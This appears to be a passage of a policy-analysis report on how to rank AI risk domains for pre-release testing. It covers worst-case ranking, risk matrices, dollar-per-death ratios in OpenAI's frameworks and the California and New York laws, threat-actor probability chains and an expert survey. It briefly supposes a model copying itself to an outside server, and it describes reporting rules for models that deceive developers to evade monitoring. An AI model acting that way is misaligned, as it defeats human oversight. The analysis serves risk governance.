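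The remaining premise is Rawls's first condition, that the probabilities are unreliable. Sunstein says they might be unreliable because the event is new or can't be repeated, the parts of a system interact in ways nobody can predict, or too many factors affect the result. All of these reasons would apply to a first large attack carried out with an AI system's help. If the premise is right, multiplying severity by probability adds noise to the ranking, and the severity estimate is the more reliable of the two.

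The rule usually drawn from these premises is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It doesn't quite justify ranking domains by their worst case, because it compares actions, not dangers. Suppose a team can test either domain A or domain B, and the worst outcome of testing A is a million deaths from B. Testing B may have the same worst outcome, since the test could miss the problem or the safeguards could fail. Strict maximin would then rank the two tests equally. To favor testing B, the argument must add that testing B makes its worst case substantially less likely, but maximin ignores probability.

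Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive under four conditions. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already recommend eliminating the worst case, because it is either fairly probable or so bad that it justifies action even if improbable. The other two are fat tails and unknown probabilities. In a later essay, he warns that eliminating a worst case can be very costly, sacrifice large benefits or create new uncertain risks. These warnings apply far more to bans and strict regulation than to tests, which leave the technology's benefits in place.

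### Objections to the worst case

One objection is that tiny probabilities can dominate the ranking. A domain with one chance in 100 million each year of killing all 8 billion people has 80 expected deaths a year, four times as many as domain A. At one chance in a billion, it has eight, fewer than half as many as A. Nobody can tell these probabilities apart, so the objection also applies to ranking by expected harm. It is more damaging to the worst-case rule, which would put this domain first at any probability assessors considered plausible.

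One response is to ignore everything below a minimum probability, as the United Kingdom's National Security Risk Assessment does with its cut-off of once in 100,000 years. Weitzman objects that people shouldn't set small, imprecise probabilities to zero, because with fat tails the discarded outcomes may matter most. Domain B's lowest estimate, 0.001%, is one in 100,000, so its unknown probability determines both its rank and whether it is listed at all.

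Critics also point out that anyone can invent a catastrophe for any domain, even for an AI system that writes recipes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who built a precautionary principle on Rawls's conditions, answers that only realistic, credible threats should count. Weitzman shows how to judge credibility by comparing climate change with two other feared disasters. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to put the probability of an asteroid disaster very low. The danger from genetically modified crops is limited because natural selection has already tried countless genetic changes and the modified plants are unlikely to outcompete wild ones. Weitzman found nothing comparable that limits climate damage.

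The test is therefore whether past frequencies or a known mechanism limit how bad things could get, or how likely that is. This test is useful for a proposed risk domain, and it would rule out the recipe story, since a poisonous recipe reaches one kitchen at a time and people would notice. But Weitzman concedes that his comparison may be "little more than raw intuition". A credibility requirement is also a rough probability judgement, since someone who rejects a story as unrealistic is estimating that its probability falls below some level, without giving a figure. So the severity floor relies on one rough probability estimate for each domain, even though it seems to avoid probabilities.

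The hardest objection to answer seems to be that worst-case ranking neglects frequent, moderate harms. Ten domains like A would together cause 200 expected deaths a year, twice as many as B at its central estimate. The worst-case rule would still rank B above each of them, and a floor of 1,000 deaths would exclude all ten. OpenAI replies that its other safety work covers harms below the floor. There is also a case for leaving frequent harms to ordinary monitoring, because companies and governments can learn from the record of past harms, whereas a pre-release test may be the only warning of a harm that has never happened. Neither reply shows that moderate harms get enough attention, because that depends on how well the other work is funded.

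A compromise is to rank by p × hᵏ, where k measures aversion to large disasters. Setting k = 1 gives expected harm, and as k grows the ranking approaches the worst-case one. Some regulators already use a version of this. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear industry's limit on the probability of an accident falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths grows tenfold, which corresponds to k = 2. For domains A and B, a k of only 1.1 ranks B first at every probability in B's range, so with even a mild aversion to large disasters, their order doesn't depend on B's unknown probability.

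The compromise requires choosing k, which is a moral decision about whether a thousand deaths in one disaster are worse than a thousand separate deaths. Test results can't inform that decision. A higher k also makes the problem of tiny probabilities worse. At k = 2, the domain that could kill everyone outranks B at B's central estimate, even if the yearly chance of that catastrophe is as low as one in 600 billion.

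### Risk matrices

Organisations that want to consider both severity and probability but lack reliable numbers often use a risk matrix. This is a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other, and each cell has a preset rating such as low, medium or high. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommended matrices to companies that aim to build AI with broadly human-level abilities, because matrices let them compare and prioritise risks.

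In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that risk matrices can rank risks in the wrong order. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) restates his example, which uses a two-by-two grid. A risk high in both frequency and severity is rated high, one low in both is rated low, and any other is rated medium. Cox then assumed that more severe events are less frequent, with frequency = z − severity for some constant z.

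For example, suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, 0.5 separates low from high, and z is 0.75.

| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Matrix rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| Middling on both | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

The middling hazard gets the lowest rating, although its expected harm is more than twice that of either of the others. This happens because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, and the matrix gives its low rating to exactly those hazards whose probability and severity are close together. With these settings, no medium hazard carries more risk than any low one, so following the ratings would be worse than picking hazards at random.

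It is natural to assume that severe AI events are rarer than mild ones, and domains A and B fit this assumption. It is less clear how often the fault matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a finer matrix on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions, using figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, yet the matrix placed the real infections in correctly ordered categories. It misordered risks only after the researchers added four artificial data points that fitted the same curve. But the low category contained risks that differed a thousandfold, so the matrix was accurate partly because it made few distinctions. The team concluded that people should use matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

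That advice is sensible, but the case for using matrices at all is fairly weak. A summary in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, describes a paper that looked for published studies showing that risk matrices improve decisions and found none. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* says that people praise matrices most when they have little or no data. In a matrix with tenfold bands, an assessor would have to place a domain like B in a single row, although its probability range covers two. That choice would determine the rating, and the finished matrix would not show the uncertainty.

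Even a correct ranking can lead to a poor selection of projects. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that if projects' results are correlated, funding them in ranked order until the money runs out conflicts with choosing the set that reduces risk most. Suppose a team can fund two of three studies. Two biology studies would each save 100 lives, but only if the same assumption holds, which has a 50% chance. A cybersecurity study would save 90 lives if a separate assumption holds, also with a 50% chance. The biology studies rank first, but funding both leaves a 50% chance of saving nobody. Funding one study of each kind cuts that chance to 25% and lowers the expected number of lives saved only from 100 to 95. A team that wants to avoid total failure would choose the mixture, but couldn't identify it by ranking the studies one at a time.

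### Risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose using probability more directly. A risk threshold sets a limit on risk, expressed as a likelihood and a severity. One of their examples is a rule that a system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Capability thresholds describe only what a model can do, so a company might unknowingly set them at very different levels of risk in different domains. Risk thresholds use the same units in every domain, which lets a company allocate its safety effort consistently. Koessler and colleagues add that risk estimates alone would achieve this, and a testing budget probably needs only the estimates.

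They recommend that a company, or preferably a regulator, first decide how much risk is acceptable. The company then models how a model's abilities could lead to harm and sets a capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed that limit. It bases release decisions mainly on this threshold, with the risk estimate as a secondary input. They also suggest that exceeding a risk threshold could trigger an extra round of in-depth tests, possibly by outsiders, which would make estimated risk a direct criterion for assigning expensive assessments.

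Their main reason for caution is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about malicious actors and society's weak points. A threshold also gives a company a motive to produce low estimates. Their remedies include having regulators check the figures and having different assessors estimate separate steps of an attack, so that no one person controls the total.

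How a company divides risks into types also affects how strict the limit should be. American rocket launches used to have a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same overall. If a company used the same limit for each AI domain, splitting one domain into three would triple the risk it accepted. OpenAI's five criteria are sensitive to boundaries in the same way.

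Later documents, such as the European Union's code of practice, have kept capability thresholds at the centre, as the proposal recommended, but have done less to define the risk limits those thresholds were supposed to be based on. OpenAI's 2025 framework says that its High threshold in biology corresponds to a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks, without saying how large an increase would be significant. The main reason for preferring capability thresholds is that testers can measure abilities more reliably than risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* weakens that reason by raising doubts about relying on capability assessments. It doesn't strengthen the case for risk thresholds much, because an estimate of risk starts from the same assessments and adds guesses about who would misuse the model and whether they would succeed.

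## Putting deaths, money and other harms on one scale

Ranking domains by expected harm requires a common unit, but biological attacks mainly kill people while cyberattacks mainly cause financial losses. A team choosing between a domain that causes 300 deaths a year and one that causes $6 billion in losses has to convert one into the other at some rate, even if nobody writes the rate down.

Several safety policies and laws set two thresholds, a number of people harmed and a sum of money, and cover any harm that reaches either, so they don't need to convert one into the other. Dividing the money by the number of people gives a figure that looks like the conversion rate the team needs.

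### The published thresholds

OpenAI has two thresholds. Its Preparedness Framework sets one for the dangers the company considers most serious. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in places such as California and the European Union, sets a far lower one.

California's threshold is in Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. New York's is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York amended the act to replace its original term for serious harm with California's term, "catastrophic risk".

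The highest casualty figure in the table comes from the top level of a five-level severity scale. Experts used the scale to rate AI risks in a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

| Threshold | People | Money | One incident only? | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "death or grave injury of thousands of people" | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" | No | $100 million, if it means 2,000 people and $200 billion |
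| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "greater than 50 fatalities" | "$1 billion of property damages or losses" | Yes | $20 million |
| California, SB 53 | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | "more than one billion dollars" in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes | $20 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | "death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people" | "more than one billion dollars" in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes | $20 million |
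| Saeri and colleagues, top level | ">1 million deaths or existential threat to humanity" | "$100B-10T+" of financial loss | No, any harm within five years | $100,000 |

The two states count a serious injury the same as a death, while OpenAI's lower threshold counts only deaths. An incident that killed 40 people and seriously injured 500 would meet the states' number but not OpenAI's. It might still fall under OpenAI's definition, which covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" those that reach the two amounts.

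### The price of a death

The US government has an official figure to compare these ratios with, the value of a statistical life. This is the amount that people would together pay to remove small risks adding up to one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives that figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

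The two states' ratio of $20 million per death is about 1.4 times the official value of $14.2 million, which is surprisingly close. At the official value, 50 deaths are equivalent to $710 million, so the laws are slightly more sensitive to deaths than to money. If nobody dies, however, the same ratio values each serious injury at $20 million.

OpenAI's higher threshold is too vague to imply a single dollar value per death. "Thousands" of deaths could mean anything from 1,000 to nearly 10,000, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars could mean anything from $100 billion to nearly $1 trillion, so the implied value could be anywhere from about $10 million to nearly $1 billion per death. The official value is near the bottom of that range, where about 7,000 deaths equal $100 billion.

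The survey's scale puts a million deaths at the same level as a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 a death. The official value is $14.2 million a death, 142 times higher. The full scale, which MIT FutureTech publishes, is also inconsistent between levels. "Severe" harm begins at 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million a death, but "catastrophic" harm begins at a ratio of $100,000 a death. Someone averse to large disasters would want the money equivalent of each death to rise with the size of the disaster, or at least to stay the same.

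The official value is also not settled. It is based on what people pay to avoid small, ordinary risks, so it may not apply to a disaster that kills thousands at once. A Federal Register (2026) notice cites objections to an American safety agency's proposal to double the adult value for children. At the doubled value of $28.4 million, 50 children's deaths would be worth $1.42 billion, and the states' threshold would be less sensitive to those deaths than to money.

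### Whether the ratio is a real exchange rate

Suppose a rule covers harms of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives the value its drafters place on a life only if they consider the two amounts equally severe. Say they want to cover every harm above some severity S, measured in dollars, and they value a death at v. If 50 deaths and $1 billion both lie exactly at S, then 50v = $1 billion and v is $20 million. But the drafters may have picked two amounts that were obviously bad enough. In that case, we know only that 50v and $1 billion are both at least S, which is compatible with almost any value of v.

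The drafting history supports the second explanation. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of California's bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people and the monetary threshold at more than $1 billion. New York's original act had similar thresholds of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). Both states then halved the number of people but kept the monetary threshold, which doubled the implied dollar value of a casualty from $10 million to $20 million. It seems unlikely that legislators in either state had decided a life was worth twice as much.

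Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level of their scale might not be equivalent. They suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. If two experts both gave a risk a 20% chance of catastrophe, one could therefore have meant a loss equivalent to 7,000 deaths and the other a million actual deaths.

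Thresholds like these also can't add deaths and property damage together. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both of California's thresholds, even though its total harm would be $1.7 billion at the law's implied ratio of dollars to deaths.

The ratios of money to deaths in these thresholds are poor evidence of what people think a life is worth. They still affect rankings, because anyone who uses a threshold to compare domains treats its number of deaths and its sum of money as equally bad, whatever the drafters intended.

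### Moving the threshold

The following events are invented, and each involves the kind of AI conduct that the laws cover.

| Event | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 1 million people or $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical attack kills 60 people | In | Out | Out |
| A cyberattack destroys $5 billion of data and equipment | In | Out | Out |
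| An outbreak kills 20,000 people | In | In | Out |
| A cyberattack destroys $150 billion of data and equipment | In | In | In |
| A pandemic kills 2 million people | In | In | In |

The survey's scale ranks the outbreak and the larger cyberattack in the wrong order. Only the cyberattack reaches the top level, but at the official value of a statistical life, the outbreak's 20,000 deaths are equivalent to $284 billion, nearly twice the damage from the cyberattack. A team that ranked domains this way would move specialists from biology to cybersecurity because of the ratio between the scale's round-number thresholds for deaths and money.

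Lowering a threshold also helps some domains more than others. Moving from OpenAI's higher threshold to its lower one cuts the required financial loss about a hundredfold, from $100 billion to $1 billion, but cuts the required number of people harmed only about twentyfold, from 1,000 to 50. Domains whose harm is mainly financial therefore benefit more.

OpenAI says it set the higher threshold so that the most severe risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". This is a reasonable way to ration scarce testing, since a threshold that every domain meets doesn't help to choose between them. The drawback is that a chemical attack killing 60 people would not count, though it would be a disaster by any ordinary standard. OpenAI now has both thresholds, and notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the document it wrote for regulators.

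Gaps between severity levels can matter as much as how high the levels are set. On the survey's scale, "severe" financial losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones start at $100 billion. The trading agents in the earlier example, with a best estimate of $90 billion in losses, would fit neither level. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% probability line they use for comparison.

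California's law would probably not cover the trading agents either, for different reasons. Much of the cost of a market crash is a fall in share prices, and the law does not count lost equity value as property damage. Lawful trading that causes a crash also falls outside the three kinds of model conduct the law covers: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or certain serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight; and evading the control of the developer or user.

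### Harms that neither number captures

A manipulated election may do harm without killing anyone or destroying property. The survey's scale tries to include such harms by describing each level of severity in ten areas, among them democratic norms, civil rights and privacy. It rates election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns as "minor", the same level as a financial loss of $10,000 to $1 million. It rates an authoritarian takeover as "severe", the same level as a loss of $100 million, though few people would accept either comparison.

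The instructions made this worse by telling experts to use the highest level that any of the ten areas reached. A privacy breach affecting more than a million people therefore gets the same "severe" rating as an event that also kills 100,000 people and brings down a national power grid. Some harms had no area of their own. For risks to the welfare of AI systems, for example, the experts had to adapt the column on human rights, which they found difficult.

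OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and influence operations, without requiring a minimum number of deaths or dollars in losses. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but its work on manipulation is still at an early stage and has not produced such an estimate. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release.

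Loss of control is hard to place on this scale because the event testers worry about can happen well before any casualty. Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server, and its developer finds and deletes the copy a week later. The harm is close to zero, but the incident is still alarming. One solution is to count the deaths it could have led to, but the total would then depend on a tiny, unknown probability, as it did for domain B.

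The California and New York laws count a model's evasion of control as a catastrophic risk only if it could lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. But developers must also report a loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury. They must report certain cases where a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The rules therefore cover some harmless warning signs by describing behaviour that a developer can observe, rather than counting the eventual damage. California allows 15 days for the report and New York 72 hours.

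### Harm that accumulates

Both states, and OpenAI in its lower threshold, require the casualties or damage to come from a single incident. If criminals used a model to run separate frauds that cost their victims $20 million a week, the total would pass $1 billion within a year, but no single fraud would come near that amount. Similarly, if a model's bad medical advice killed one person a day in different hospitals, it would kill 365 people in a year, more than seven times the states' threshold, without causing an incident that counts.

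The rule also depends on what counts as one incident, and California's law defines "critical safety incident" but not "incident". For example, a model could use one software flaw to take $100,000 from each of 11,000 companies. That could be one incident with $1.1 billion in damage or 11,000 incidents with $100,000 each. Lawyers would probably argue for one incident because the method and the attacker were the same. That argument would be weaker if different criminals discovered the same method.

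A fair argument for the rule is that it is easier to establish that a model materially contributed to one identifiable disaster than to a slow rise in fraud or unemployment, which has many causes. But a slow harm can be large even if a model's contribution to it is hard to establish. In the survey, which asked about total harm over five years, experts put environmental damage and unemployment among the risks most likely to become catastrophic.

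### One scale or several

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It recommends quantifying risks wherever the modelling is good enough. If every risk is expressed as an X% chance of Y harm, a regulator can add up the risks from different companies, and a developer can compare how much each safeguard reduces risk with what it costs. Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity a good candidate for this because small attacks are likely to come before large ones and existing reporting systems will record many of them.

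The same experts think that damage to the information environment or to fundamental rights is "inherently qualitative". For these harms they recommend describing representative scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions of it as lower ones. A developer can use these tiers to judge how bad things have become within one domain, but a testing team can't use them to decide whether a partly realised election scenario deserves more specialists than a 1% chance of a $1 billion cyberattack. Caputo and colleagues also doubt that anyone yet knows how to weigh economic growth against expected deaths from terrorism, so even two harms that are well quantified may not fit on one scale.

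A team can often use break-even analysis to compare deaths and money without choosing an exact rate. For example, the domain with 300 expected deaths a year and the one with $6 billion of expected losses are equal at $20 million a death. The financial domain ranks first at the official value and the deadly one ranks first at double that value, so in this case the team has to choose between the two rates. If the expected losses were $600 million, the break-even rate would be $2 million a death, and of the rates already discussed, only those implied by the survey's scale would put the financial domain first.

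This method doesn't work for harms to elections or civil rights, because there is no number to divide by. A team that wants to test for those harms could reserve a fixed share of its budget for them, say 15 weeks out of 100, and rank the remaining domains by deaths and money. The team would have to defend the size of that share as a value judgement.

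## Estimating probability: threat actors, pathways and expert judgement

A figure such as 300 expected deaths a year depends on a probability that someone has to estimate. Published criteria mostly avoid this by asking whether a harm is plausible, meaning that someone can describe a causal pathway to it, instead of asking for a numerical probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance quantitatively, because its thresholds included no probabilities.

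Adding detail to an attack scenario can make it more convincing but less probable, because each added step is another chance for the plan to fail. If every step has an 80% chance of working, a four-step attack succeeds 41% of the time and a ten-step attack 11% of the time. A vivid scenario may therefore be a poor reason to fund a test. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that researchers often develop scenarios and risk estimates separately, so detailed scenarios tend to lack numerical estimates.

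### From a threat model to a number

A threat model becomes a probability when someone estimates each of its parts:

successful attacks a year = actors who could try × share who want to × chance that each tries in a year × s₁ × s₂ × …

Here s₁ is the chance of completing the first step, and each later s is the chance of completing a step given that the earlier ones worked. Multiplying the result by the harm from one successful attack gives expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a shorter version of this formula for biological attacks, multiplying attempts per year by the chance of completing every stage and by casualties per successful attack.

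The numbers below are invented. The attack has four steps: planning, obtaining materials, production and use.

| Threat actor | Could try | Want to | Try in a given year | Attempts a year | Success at the four steps | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000,000 people | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1 | 50%, 40%, 2%, 25% | 0.0010 |
| Skilled groups | 200 groups | 5% | 2% | 0.2 | 90%, 50%, 20%, 50% | 0.0090 |
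| States | 20 states | 5% | 0.1% | 0.001 | 100%, 100%, 90%, 90% | 0.0008 |

Together they produce about 0.011 successful attacks a year, which is roughly a 28% chance of at least one in 30 years.

Suppose a new AI model is so good at planning that nobody fails at that step. Novices and skilled groups each add 0.001 successful attacks a year, and the 30-year chance rises to 32%. Now suppose the model instead gives good advice during production, which raises the chance of success at that step from 2% to 10% for novices, from 20% to 40% for skilled groups and from 90% to 95% for states. Novices add 0.004 attacks a year, skilled groups add 0.009, and the 30-year chance rises to 51%. In this example, testing production advice deserves far more effort than testing planning knowledge, although planning questions are probably easier to write.

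Testing an AI model can improve the estimates for the steps, but it reveals almost nothing about how many people want to attack. If ten times as many novices wanted to, help with production would add 0.04 attacks a year among them, more than four times the increase among skilled groups. The priority would then shift from skilled groups to novices because of a number that no test of the model can supply.

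AI could also change how many people attempt attacks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses the verbal probability scale of British intelligence assessments to rate this and other effects of AI on catastrophic terrorism. It rates increases in attempts and in their success rate as "likely or probable", and an increase in severity as a "realistic possibility". These ratings cover whether each factor will rise, not by how much, so they can't be used in the chain above.

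The uncertainties about different steps are linked, so multiplying the steps' average probabilities can give the wrong answer. Suppose assessors think an AI model is equally likely to be good or bad at this sort of work, and each of four steps has a 90% chance of success if it is good and a 10% chance if it is bad. Each step then averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 6%. But the true chance that all four succeed is 33%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current risk models assume independence anyway. Estimating the links is laborious because a model with five parameters has ten pairs to consider, and one with ten has 45.

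An attacker may also have several routes through a step. If a novice has a 2% chance of succeeding at production by hand and an independent 10% chance by an automated route, trying both gives an 11.8% chance of completing the step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that automated laboratories, automated DNA synthesis and AI design tools may turn some physical obstacles into information problems, which AI can help with more readily. A step that testers had reasonably ignored because it required manual skill could then become the one to test.

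### How the assumed actor decides the test

Novices are numerous but fail at steps that specialists find routine, so the relevant test is whether a model can get them past those steps. Skilled groups already know the routine material, so a model helps them only if it solves problems they cannot, which a test made up of textbook questions would not measure. States can usually succeed without AI, so a model can do little to raise their chance of success, though it might make their weapons more harmful or their programmes faster.

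*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's biological threshold, which covers two of these actors. A model crosses it if it could help a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent or help an expert make a novel threat. The two conditions need different studies, because a laboratory trial with novices, like the eight-week one described earlier, provides almost no evidence about experts.

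Cybersecurity researchers have a finer scale, which classifies operations from OC1, an amateur's attempt, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) combined this scale with types of target and methods of attack to get a long list of scenarios, then cut it to nine. They favoured attacks that had been common, removed unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, and kept only those in which they expected AI to help.

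These are sensible ways to save work, but a filter based on past frequency and present realism could also remove attacks that AI would make possible for the first time. Murray and colleagues partly allowed for this by modelling ransomware and infrastructure attacks against both small and large targets, to see whether AI lets attackers attack larger targets than they could before. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed signs for infrastructure. They also did not find that AI consistently helped weaker attackers more than stronger ones, so a team should not assume that novices are always the attackers to test for.

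### Quantitative risk models

Nuclear engineers have used chains like these for decades. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each one a probability and combined them. This approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, requires people to specify in advance how a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues consider it a poor fit for general-purpose AI without a lot of adaptation, because such systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody listed. In one adaptation they describe, assessors work through a fixed taxonomy of what a system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. The assessors trace pathways forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, and report bands of risk with written assumptions rather than exact probabilities.

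SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has gone further in quantifying risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines scenarios with estimates and uses expert judgement where data are missing. Murray and colleagues applied this method to their nine cyberattacks, taking the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. They first used records of past attacks to estimate the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage for each attack in a world without useful AI.

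They then linked these quantities to something testers can measure, an AI system's performance on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to find them. Experts estimated how each part of the attack would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve a given benchmark task. A simulation repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them together to produce a spread of possible yearly losses in dollars.

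This takes a lot of expert time. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, which required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five invented experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

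The models estimated that the best AI of October 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Estimated risk fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to an artefact. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare large losses that raise the average.

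The team could compare human and simulated experts on ransomware against small firms, where the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts also disagreed with each other far more about quantities than about probabilities. Total added risk was much higher using the human experts' estimates, in some cases more than ten times as high.

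The phishing result is also hard to interpret, because neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people). The estimate extrapolates from hacking puzzles to persuasive emails. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope evaluators can use such models to find where a new benchmark would reduce uncertainty most, but in this first attempt all four factors contributed about equally to it.

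Risk estimates for biological attacks are less developed than those for cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives a formula for biological attacks but no values for attempts or casualties. Jackson and colleagues add that neither biological weapons nor loss of control has a shared catalogue of steps like the one for cyberattacks. A testing team comparing the three risks would have estimates in dollars for cyberattacks, a formula with missing values for biological attacks and very little for loss of control.

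Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, warn that many current methods may produce lower bounds, because they add up only the scenarios that someone chose to model. They think this matters less for setting priorities than for declaring a system safe, since two models can give different estimates of total damage and still show that the same safeguard helps most. This reasoning works best within a domain, because lower bounds can mislead when they are used to compare domains. If modellers have covered 80% of the risk in cybersecurity and 10% of the risk in loss of control, equal estimates would mean that the actual risk from loss of control is eight times as large. Setting priorities by such estimates would direct testing effort to the domains that had been modelled most.

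The hardest problem is checking the estimates. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes these models cover have not happened. Modellers can still vary an uncertain input and see how much the result changes. If it changes little, errors in that input matter less, though the model's structure could still be wrong.

### What 272 experts said

Another approach is to skip the chain and ask people for the final probability. Saeri and colleagues, whose severity scale is discussed in the previous section, did this for many domains at once. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and then answer again. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. They held the rounds in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026.

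The survey covered 24 domains, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the domains they said they knew, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each domain, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this twice for the five years to late 2030, once assuming that governments and organisations add no new safeguards and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

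Without new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains. The five domains with the highest average severity were these:

| Domain | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
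| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

These answers hardly separate the domains. Three of the five tie on severity, and all five intervals overlap. If a team divided 100 weeks of testing among the five in proportion to the chance of catastrophe, each would get 14 to 24 weeks, compared with 20 under an equal split. No estimate across the 24 domains fell below 5%, so the highest is at most about four times the lowest. The estimates for domain B in the earlier example spanned a factor of 100. MIT's *Severity Rankings* page presents the survey as a sorted list, which suggests a finer order than the data support.

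An average can also hide disagreement among experts. If nine experts say 5% and one says 60%, the average is 10.5%, and that one answer puts the domain above the 10% line. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so a few high answers may account for some of the 18.

The survey counts $100 billion of losses as catastrophic, so some experts may have been thinking of ordinary crime. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the figure were $300 billion, AI would need to account for only 7% of it over five years to pass $100 billion. A high probability estimate based on cybercrime would call for different tests from one based on a pandemic.

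The domains also overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the 18 domains were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. They warn against combining the estimates this way, because catastrophes in different domains are probably correlated and nobody asked the panel for a combined probability.

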